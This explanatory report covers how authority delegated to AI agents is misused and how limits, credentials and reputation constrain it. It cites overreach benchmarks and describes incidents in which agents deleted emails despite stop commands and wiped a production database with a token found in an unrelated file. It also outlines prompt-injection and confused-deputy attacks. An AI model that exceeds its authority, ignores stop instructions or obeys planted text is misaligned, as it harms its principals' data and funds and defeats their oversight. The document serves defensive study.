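# Controlling misuse of authority delegated to AI agents: action limits, commitments, reputation and deception

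## Delegated authority and the ways it can be misused

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf. For example, it can book and pay for a flight, where a chatbot would only list the options. Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this loop into three steps, repeated until the job is done: the model plans, acts with its available tools, and observes the result.

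The principal is the party that grants authority and for whom the agent acts. "Principal" and "agent" are both legal terms. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the American common-law definition, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An AI agent fits this definition only in part. It acts for someone, but it is not a legal entity, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) points out, so a court cannot fine it. Punishment after the fact does not deter it either, and *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin, Caballero et al., 2026) concludes that responsibility has to trace back to the principal who set the task. A principal may itself be an agent, as when one agent hires another for part of a job, but there is a person or an organisation somewhere at the top of the chain.

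An agent's delegated authority is what its principal has permitted it to do. Any action outside that authority is overreach, even if it is harmless or unintended.

Third parties, such as shops, banks and cloud providers, are on the other side of the agent's transactions. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, calls a third party the "relying party" because it must decide whether to honour a request from an agent it may never have dealt with. To help it decide, the agent can present a credential, a signed digital statement of what authority the principal granted, to whom and within what limits. Zagidulin and colleagues compared the main credential formats and found much the same fields in all of them: the agent, the principal, the resource, the permitted actions, further conditions, and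 the chain of earlier delegations.

Much of this traffic uses two technical standards. Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools, data sources and other services, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to find other agents, hand them tasks and get results back. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

### Able, told, authorised

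A woman asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list of suggestions, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case because something went wrong even though nothing was lost. The mail software let the agent delete mail, but its principal had authorised it only to read and recommend. A safety test that checks only for damage would pass this agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a test in which each task separately lists the instruction, the signs of a finished job and the actions outside the agent's authority, so that an agent can finish the job and still fail. In one task, the agent may consult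 a programming forum about an error, but it posts its principal's private code there before returning with the correct fix. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the test runs.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu observe that human organisations separate what people can do from what they are authorised to do partly through professional norms. An employee with a key to the records room knows that the key is not permission to read everything in it. Software needs explicit checks to maintain this separation, because without them an automated system acts up to the limit of what it can do, even when that exceeds its authority.

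Instruction and authority are harder to separate, because the principal has often expressed the authority only in the instruction. Kolt takes the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The goal is clear, but the user hasn't specified whether the agent may choose any platform, hire other agents, or commit the money without asking first. An instruction can also exceed the principal's own authority. Bucci and Lu note that an agent can only exercise authority its principal holds, so if an employee with a purchasing limit of $300 tells an agent to spend $500, the agent is not authorized to do so.

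Phil Windley, a technologist who writes on digital identity, gives an example in which Agent A authorises Agent B, which belongs to a different organisation, to spend up to $500 on computing before midnight. Suppose A's account with the cloud provider would clear a charge of $5,000. B could then spend $5,000, although A has authorised only $500 and told B to find computing for a particular job. If $90 would have covered the job, B could spend $480 and stay within its limit but still serve A poorly.

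### Within one system and across organisations

When one organisation runs both agents, it can enforce the $500 limit in software. Windley's *Delegation as Data* (2026) shows how, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Before the main agent creates a helper agent, it writes a delegation record that lists the permitted actions and an expiry time, and may also list the folders or commands the actions apply to. Every action the helper attempts then passes through an enforcement point, where software checks it against the limits before it happens. If the record has expired or does not cover the action, the action fails, regardless of the helper's prompt or reasoning. A rule enforced in this way is an action limit. If the main agent merely tells the helper to follow a rule, the rule works only as long as the helper cooperates.

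When A and agent B belong to different organisations, A no longer controls the enforcement point. B runs on someone else's computers, under rules that A can neither inspect nor change. A can send a credential, but it has no effect unless B's enforcement point, or the cloud provider's, acts on it.

Reece finds that existing authorisation methods mostly assume a shared login provider, a shared store of rules or a prior agreement, and that agents from organisations with no prior dealings have none of these. Ordinary engineering can close part of this gap, since a provider can look up the cryptographic keys of an organisation it has never heard of. The parties must still decide, once, whether to trust that the keys belong to the real-world organisation named on them, and no protocol removes that step.

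The terms of a credential can also be misunderstood. Bucci and Lu warn that two organisations may interpret the same condition differently, and that a credential always leaves out some of what the principal had in mind. For example, it may be unclear whether "computing" includes a year's storage paid for today. Windley's sample credential sets a precise expiry of one second before midnight in universal time, but for a principal in Denver in winter that is just before five in the afternoon. The sample also gives its purpose as a short English phrase about temporary computing capacity, which a simple numerical check cannot evaluate.

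Delegated authority can be misused in ordinary deployments. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the parties to a typical MCP deployment as a user, a host application, clients, servers, authorisation servers and the databases or services behind them, often with organisational boundaries in between. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share, from a single organisation governing every agent, through several organisations accepting the rules of a shared platform or marketplace, to agents meeting on the open internet with no central authority. As shared governance decreases, the deploying organisation is in charge of fewer of the useful controls.

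### Windley's proposal

In March 2026 Windley proposed an approach for cases where no single party controls both ends. His recap of the series, *Agentic AI and Dynamic Authorization* (2026), argues that handing over a credential is not enough, and that agents also need policies, promises and reputation. Policies are action limits, and promises are commitments in which an agent declares how it will behave. Reputation is a record of past conduct that others use to decide whether, and how far, to trust an agent.

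The exchange between the two agents has six steps.

1. Agent B promises to stay within any spending limit that A sets, in a signed statement that also describes how B will enforce it.
2. Agent A weighs the promise against its own record of earlier dealings with B.
3. If satisfied, A issues the credential: up to $500, for computing, before midnight.
4. Agent B buys the computing. B's own limits take the terms of the credential as inputs, and B may also show the credential to the provider as proof of its authority.
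5. Agent A observes the outcome, through signals from the provider's system or through evidence such as a cryptographic receipt.
6. Agent A updates its record of B, and the new record shapes the next decision to delegate.

Only the fourth step can stop a bad purchase, because the earlier steps are forecasts and the later ones happen after the money has gone. Even then, B controls the only check unless the provider runs one too. At a first meeting, A has no record to consider in step two.

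Windley argues for combining limits, promises and reputation because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Limits alone leave A and B with no shared expectation of what B will do with the authority. A promise without enforcement only states an intention, so he wants B to derive its promises from the limits it actually operates under. Reputation alone only helps in judging B's behavior after the fact.

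His version of reputation is unusually private, because each agent keeps its own memory and two agents may reach opposite verdicts on B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, instead defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold that each delegator applies to that history. If memories stay private, A learns nothing when B cheats someone else.

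Windley grants in a footnote that the arrangement he calls a "society of agents" does not eliminate fraud or intentional deception, and that an agent might still break its promises, misuse its authority or misrepresent its capabilities. He claims only that it reduces accidental or careless misuse and lets the ecosystem adapt to bad actors over time.

That claim is sensible but hard to pin down, since almost any safeguard reduces something and almost any market adapts eventually. Windley argues from design and offers no measurements. The part about accidents depends mainly on action limits and can be tested directly. The part about adaptation needs more than he specifies, because an ecosystem will adapt slowly if each agent remembers only its own bad experiences.

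### Four ways to spend $620

Suppose A finds charges of $620 the next morning, $120 over the limit. Tomašev and colleagues complain that delegation between AI systems is currently too opaque to tell incompetence from malice. The bill illustrates this, since it has at least four possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

In the most innocent case, B misreads a currency. The provider quotes 496 pounds, which B takes for dollars. At $1.25 to the pound, the bill is $620. An action limit is the natural remedy, provided the software converts the price before comparing it with the limit. This is easy to get wrong. Windley's sample credential gives the limit as 500 with no currency, although his sample promise lists the currency among the inputs B's check requires. B's commitment would not have stopped the purchase, since B was trying to honor it, but an attempt to match the promise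 to the credential might have exposed the missing field before any money was spent. Reputation could only lead A to go elsewhere next time.

B may instead read a web page while comparing prices, where someone has planted a sentence telling passing agents that the customer has approved a higher budget of $700. B treats the sentence as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, class it as a new form of the "confused deputy", a program with genuine permissions that an outsider tricks into misusing them. A limit stops the $620 payment if its figure comes from the signed credential and not from anything B has read since. It would not stop B from paying $480 to the attacker's own shop for worthless computing, because, as Reece states, constraints on delegated authority do not prevent an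 agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds. B's commitment does not help either, because B made it sincerely. B's reputation suffers, while the author of the web page may have no record to lose.

A third possibility is that B breaks its promise on purpose. For example, its operator might earn a commission on computing and set B to overspend whenever the principal seems unlikely to complain. In that case the promise was a lie when B signed it, and the overspending is fraud, meaning a deliberate false statement or concealment intended to make another party act to its own loss. The operator can switch off B's own action limit, so the limit has to be outside the operator's control. A provider could read the credential and refuse the excess, or A could cap the payment account at $500. Failing that, A has to rely on commitment and reputation. The commitment binds only if breaking it carries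 a penalty, and reputation deters only an operator that wants more business from A or from anyone A talks to. The bad record must also attach to a person or institution that cares about it, since, as Bucci and colleagues stress, nobody can sanction the agent itself. Chan and colleagues propose ways to tie agents to legal identities, much as licence plates and registries tie cars to drivers.

Finally, B may have claimed an ability it lacks. Before A hired it, B said it could track its spending, but it only compares each purchase with the limit separately and keeps no running total. It buys from five providers at $124 each, for a total of $620. Each purchase is far below $500, so it passes B's check, and it would also pass a check by a provider that saw only its own sale. A limit on A's payment account would work, because all the charges go through it. B's commitment does not protect A, because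 B cannot do what it promised. A good reputation could even mislead A, since B might have earned it on a hundred single-purchase jobs that never required a running total. Whether this is fraud depends on what B's operator knew.

A statement of this kind is a capability claim. In A2A, an agent publishes what it can do and how to reach it in a standard form called an agent card. Since March 2026 the A2A specification has supported signed cards. The signature helps A establish who issued the card, but it does not establish that B can add.

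All four stories assume that B can reach A's money only through the credential. If A had also left B logged in to A's cloud account, B could have spent the $620 without presenting the credential to anyone. Reece treats this as separate from misuse within the granted scope, and leaves it to whoever builds the surrounding system to ensure that agents hold no spare passwords or open sessions and that providers refuse any that an agent tries to use.

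## Accidental overreach and how common it is

Overreach is any action an agent takes outside its delegated authority. It is accidental when nobody intended it, which excludes cases where an operator programs the agent to overspend or an attacker plants instructions for it to find.

Error, harm and disobedience can each happen without overreach, though people often confuse them with it. If a principal asks an agent for recommendations and it recommends deleting an important email, it has made an error within its authority. An agent can do serious harm by deleting a folder as instructed, if that folder held the only copy of a contract. An agent that writes a summary in English when its principal asked for French has disobeyed, but it hasn't done anything that needed further permission. Overreach can also happen without disobedience, because principals rarely list everything that is off limits.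 For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder doesn't usually tell it to leave the passwords alone.

In one task from Zhang and colleagues, an agent that may consult a programming forum posts its principal's private code there. This case is a good test of the definition. The agent found the right fix and broke no explicit rule, since the task didn't forbid posting. The leaked code may do harm, but even a harmless post would have been overreach, because a post under the principal's name is a public statement by the principal, and permission to read a forum doesn't cover that.

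Many programmers would take "consult" to include asking a question. If the principal meant it that way, only the private code was outside the agent's authority. The definition cannot remove this ambiguity because it depends on what the principal granted, and people can disagree about that.

Zhang and colleagues found such a disagreement when they checked their automated judge, a language model, against a human. A principal had asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human counted the extra details as overreach, while the judge treated them as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both reviewed.

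### How often agents overreach in tests

Zhang and colleagues published the AuthorizationBench test in October 2026. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of forbidden actions, which together they call the task's authorisation contract. The agent sees only the instruction. After the run, a judge reads the full log and decides separately whether the agent met any of the criteria and whether it took any of the forbidden actions.

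The researchers based the tasks on 44 real cases of overreach, which they collected from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They then made 242 variants by changing one feature at a time, such as the setting, the harm that overreach would do, or the pressure on the agent to overreach. In some tasks, an old instruction remains in the agent's memory after circumstances have changed. In others, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone with no authority makes the forbidden action sound reasonable.

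Nothing in the test environment blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the job without it. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions and refuses to approve anything on the forbidden list, but never volunteers a warning.

The researchers ran all 286 tasks on four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools). This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

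The overall overreach rate was 19.2%, but rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Completed runs included overreach at nearly the same rate as runs overall, 19.1%, so finishing the task was no sign of good conduct. A single run without overreach is also weak evidence that an agent will not overreach on the same task. When the researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration produced overreach at least once.

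Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied the same problem in programming tools. They call an action overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys. This definition is narrower than overreach because it does not count unauthorised reading of files outside the listed locations.

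In one example, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old leftover, but it holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Qu and colleagues checked each candidate scenario against three scripted agents (cautious, moderate and overeager) and accepted it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one. They then ran about 7,500 tests on four coding agents with six underlying models, recording shell commands and the agents' internal file operations. They used fixed rules to determine whether an agent had set off a trap. The average overeager rate was 10.8%.

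That average is probably too high. When two people reviewed 50 of the runs, they confirmed 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and considered none of the other 25 overeager. All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario, in which a rule flagged runs because of an empty file record. This kind was among the most frequently flagged for three of the four agents.

### What changes the rate

More reasoning does not reliably reduce overreach. In AuthorizationBench, the overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, a difference well within chance. But some models moved in opposite directions. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A model that thinks for longer has more time both to notice a boundary and to find extra things to do.

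Agents also don't seem to hold back much when overreach would be harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action directly harmed safety or privacy. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% on the harmless ones, a difference that is not statistically reliable.

In 87 pairs of tasks, one version contained malicious text, such as a forged approval, and the other contained only an ordinary pressure. Agents overreached less often with the malicious text (17.6% of runs) than with the ordinary pressure (23.5%). One plausible reason is that developers have spent years training models to resist planted instructions, and much less time on awkward workflows and vague requests. This doesn't make attackers the smaller danger, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.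 But a company that defends only against attackers will miss much of the problem. The headline figure of 19.2% is also not purely a measure of accidents, since 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious text.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may well prevent overreach, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the researchers let the agents choose whether to ask. Whatever leads an agent to ask, such as a cautious disposition or an obvious ambiguity in the task, could also lead it to stay in bounds. The association remained after statistical adjustment for the model, harness, effort and domain, but adjustment cannot remove the effect of unmeasured differences.

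The timing of the questions also weakens the case that asking prevents overreach. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked anything, it asked its first question only after the first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. Unlike most real people, the simulated principal also always knew what it wanted, replied at once and never tired of being asked. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause. A later section covers how well human approval works in practice.

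The two benchmarks disagree about the harness. Qu and colleagues found very large differences between coding agents running the same model:

| Coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

They attribute OpenHands' low rates to its design, which stops to ask before continuing, while the other three harnesses go ahead by default. Yet in AuthorizationBench, OpenHands averaged 18.1%, barely below the other two harnesses' 19.6% and 19.7%. The studies used different versions of OpenHands and different tasks, so the harness may matter much more for cleaning up files than for handling email. A buyer should not assume that a harness with a good record in one kind of work will do as well in another.

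A high rate also does not necessarily mean the worst damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest rate in the table, but it triggered 14 of the traps that Qu and colleagues classify as critical, while GLM-4.6 triggered 39 in the same tool.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits in the prompt reduces overreach. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the user had consented to. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overreached with that paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached 3.9% of the time with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. They conclude that a benchmark that spells out the limits measures whether an agent can match its actions against a list, and no longer whether it can work out the limits for itself.

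Principals can write down an agent's limits with little effort, and doing so sometimes helps a lot, but nobody has shown that it helps much on average. The 17-point drop came from 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues chose by hand. In the main set of 500, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points, which chance could easily produce.

### Why these are not everyday rates

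Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which an agent had already overreached and then built a pressure towards overreach into every task. The rate they found under these conditions does not show how often agents overreach in ordinary use, so it does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised.

*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to the work on overeager coding agents, reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs. In one task, a simple database migration, all four of the agent and model pairings shown leaked live passwords. The overall rate is close to the 19.2% from AuthorizationBench, but this agreement means little because the researchers designed their scenarios to elicit the behaviour. Either figure could have been quite different with temptations that were harder or easier to resist.

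Some features of the tests instead tend to make overreach look rarer than it is. AuthorizationBench counts only the forbidden actions on its list, so it misses unforeseen kinds of overreach. Its runs also stop after about five minutes or 35 turns, while many people now leave agents working for hours. Measuring the everyday rate would require a random sample of real delegated tasks, with someone checking each one against what the principal had permitted. No one has published such a sample, and ordinary users notice only some of what their agents do.

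The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and conditions, and for showing that capable agents still overreach without an attacker. Two incidents from the first half of 2026 show how this happens outside a test.

### An inbox and a database

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw for weeks to sort a small practice inbox before she tried it on her real one in February 2026. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

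A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

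Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. This probably explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

The case also shows that an agent can overreach by violating an instruction it has lost, even though this isn't disobedience in any ordinary sense. Overreach depends on what the principal granted, regardless of what the agent remembers. Once Yue's new messages arrived, the agent was also disobeying by carrying on.

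Afterwards the agent apologised, said it had saved a rule to get approval first, and promised it wouldn't happen again. The promise deserves little weight because the new rule is another piece of text that the agent has to read and follow, and the last one had just failed to stop it.

The second incident did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, its founder Jer Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment. This is a separate copy of the system used for testing.

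According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups stored beside it were gone. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

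*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms the main events. The token carried the widest access Railway offers, and the command went to an older interface that deleted data immediately, whereas the same deletion through Railway's website would have been delayed by 48 hours. Crane's account differs on one point, complaining that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

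Crane wrote about the incident while the data still seemed lost, and many retellings omit that Railway later recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirm the recovery, after some 30 hours of disruption.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is better treated as another guess, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. If it is accurate, the agent made two separate mistakes. It misjudged which data the command would delete, and it overreached. Had the guess been right, PocketOS would have lost only test data, but the agent would still have deleted a volume that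 nobody had asked it to touch, with a token that nobody had given it for the job.

It is less clear whether the agent disobeyed. The rule it said it had broken forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the delete command was not a git command. A rule in the prompt can only forbid what its author thought of. Yue and Crane both relied on such written rules, and neither had an action limit enforced in software to stop the agent from running the delete command.

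### What companies report

Incidents like these become public because someone chose to write about them. A survey published in August 2026 by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, gives a broader view. Of the 202 technology and security leaders surveyed, 65% said an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access at their organisation.

TechInformed divides the 65% whose agents acted out of scope into 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it did any real damage. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead treats the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would mean that only about 19% of the whole sample suffered an impact. TechInformed's reading must be right. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* gives more exact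 figures, including 35.6% for near misses, and these add up to 65% only if both are shares of everyone surveyed.

Cequence Security sponsored the survey. It sells products for controlling AI agents and so benefits from a high number, which is a reason to look closely at the sample and the question. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the respondents as leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying agents or only evaluating them. This excluded small businesses such as PocketOS. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample of large organisations, the margin of error would be about seven points either way.

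The question is a bigger problem. "Outside its intended scope" could include an agent's mistakes, and the report does not break the impacts down by type or severity. The 65% is also a share of organisations, not actions. A company whose agents exceeded their scope once in a million tasks gives the same answer as one whose agents do so every day, so the figure is not comparable with the 19.2% from AuthorizationBench.

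The survey may also undercount overreach, because some of the third of respondents who reported none may not have seen it. About 47% of respondents had no automated central inventory of their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Seven of the organisations said they usually first heard about out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

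An earlier survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found a somewhat lower share, 53%, in April. Its sponsor, Zenity, also sells security for AI agents. The gap between the surveys could reflect four more months of deployment, but it could just as easily come from different samples and questions.

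## Technical action limits: what they can and cannot enforce

An AI agent's model only produces text. To delete an email, it writes a structured request called a tool call, which names a tool and supplies values, such as the message number. Other software then carries out the request. An action limit applies after the model writes the request and before the software deletes the email.

### How a check works

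*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement system of this kind and illustrates it with an agent working through a to-do list. The agent has to summarise its user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

Suppose the agent falls for it and proposes a call to the email-sending tool. Progent intercepts the call and looks up the rules for that tool. It checks the values in the call against the conditions of the rules that forbid calls, then against those of the rules that allow them. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and no rule lets this agent send email, so it returns an error message and the agent goes back to its task. The agent's next call posts the summary to Slack, which a rule allows as long as the recipient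 is the user. A rule can also end the run or hold a call until the user decides.

Bucci and colleagues divide this process between a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point determines whether the rules permit the action, given context such as the time, the credential and the amount already spent. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. When a check cannot be completed, for example because the decision point is offline, most systems let the action go ahead. Bucci and colleagues want systems to refuse by default, with deliberate exceptions for cases such as emergency access.

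Progent's check does not use the agent's model, so no argument from the agent can change the result. An instruction in a prompt is only text for the model to read, and the model may misread it or lose it, as Summer Yue's agent did.

This protection only covers calls that pass through the enforcement point. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds a check to Pi, an open-source coding agent that reports each tool call before running it and lets other software block it. One of Pi's four built-in tools runs shell commands, which can read or change files just as the dedicated file tools can. A rule on the file tools therefore achieves little unless the check also interprets shell commands.

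An agent can also bypass a check if it has a password or token for the service that the check protects, like the token that PocketOS's agent found in a file. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never holds, however it reasons. Some systems therefore keep the user's credentials in a separate program, which attaches them to a request only after the request passes the check.

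### Least privilege

An enforcement point applies whatever rules it has, so it gives no protection if those rules allow every action. The usual standard for the rules is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the call contains, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. An agent that suggests which emails to delete could do its job with a tool for reading mail but no tool for deleting it. It might need only the last month's messages, and perhaps only their senders and subject lines.

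Commercial products have not always met this standard. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for several services with those their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. Its permissions covered changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connection as read-only.

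The least permissive option is not always clear. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission system. MiniScope, the researchers' own enforcement system, chooses the combination that unlocks the fewest operations. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it treats reading a calendar and deleting one as equally serious. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where two permissions are each sufficient and neither includes the other. For example, one permission might let an agent read every calendar and another let it edit a single one, so somebody has to decide which risk matters less.

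An agent can also choose a bad plan and request only the permissions that plan needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can prepare a report on its own computer or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the service, it needs permission to send the records there. A system that examines only this plan will find no unnecessary permissions to remove, even though preparing the report locally would have disclosed less.

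### Capability tokens and attenuation

A computer system can keep a central list of who may do what, or issue capability tokens. A capability token is an unforgeable piece of data that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it in specified ways. "Capability" here means a right, not the agent's competence.

Tokens are useful for delegation because a holder can pass one on with less authority but never with more. This is called attenuation. If agent B holds a token for $500, it can give a helper a token for $200 but not one for $900.

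Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google published in 2014, show how mathematics can guarantee this. The issuer has a secret key K and uses it to compute a signature for the token. Each holder who adds a restriction computes a new signature from the old one and passes on only the new one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $500")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $200")

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The helper receives s₂ and the list of restrictions, so it can add another restriction, but it can't work out s₁, which it would need to remove the $200 limit. Adding "at most $900" wouldn't raise the limit, since the $200 restriction would still apply. When someone presents the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from K and accepts the request only if the final signature matches and the request meets every restriction.

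*Authority Is Not a String* applies the same idea to coding agents. Its software sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files, so text planted in a file cannot raise that limit. Helpers can receive only authority that falls within it.

Bucci and colleagues warn that forbidding agents from passing on authority backfires, because agents that cannot hand over a limited token end up sharing their full credentials. They also point out that an agent may combine tokens from several sources. For example, one token might let it read customer records and another let it email people outside the company. Even if each token is properly attenuated, together they let the agent send out the customer list, which neither grantor may have intended.

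### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing file. A user without permission to write to that file gave its name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

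The operating system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out. With capability tokens, the user would have had to supply a token for the output file along with its name. The user had no token for the billing file, so the trick would have failed.

An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads text from strangers while holding its principal's permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised.

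Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap on a simulated shop, using a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call because the tool was on the agent's list of allowed tools and the account number was in the right format. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, refused the same call because the account was not on a list of verified accounts. The operator writes that list, and the design requires that no model output can change it. If the model could add accounts, a sentence planted in its input could make it add the attacker's.

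Capability tokens solve less of the problem for agents than for compilers. A programmer can write a compiler to use the user's token for the user's file and its own token for everything else. A language model reads its principal's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream, so a planted sentence may lead it to use the principal's token for the attacker's request. The check passes because the principal did issue the token and it is valid. Limits on values still help because they reduce what the attacker can obtain. If every payment must go to a verified account, a fooled agent can still pay the wrong supplier, but it can't pay an attacker whose account isn't verified.

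### The $500 credential, field by field

Windley's sample credential authorizes up to $500 of computing before midnight. Software can check some of its seven fields much better than others.

| Field | What software can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: agent A | The signature matches A's key | Whether A had the authority to grant this |
| Subject: agent B | The agent presenting it holds B's key | Who else has access to that key |
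| Capability: purchase of computing | The seller's product category matches | Whether the seller chose the right category |
| Maximum spend: 500 | The total does not exceed 500 | The currency, and who keeps the total |
| Expiry: one second before midnight | The time of the purchase | How long the purchase goes on costing money |
| Purpose: temporary computing capacity | Very little | What B does with the computing |
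| Signature | Nobody has altered the other fields | Whether the terms were sensible |

Amount and expiry are the easiest limits to check because they are a number and a time, but programmers still make mistakes with them. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if it was greater than the ceiling. A caller could enter "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", and the payment passed because NaN is not greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

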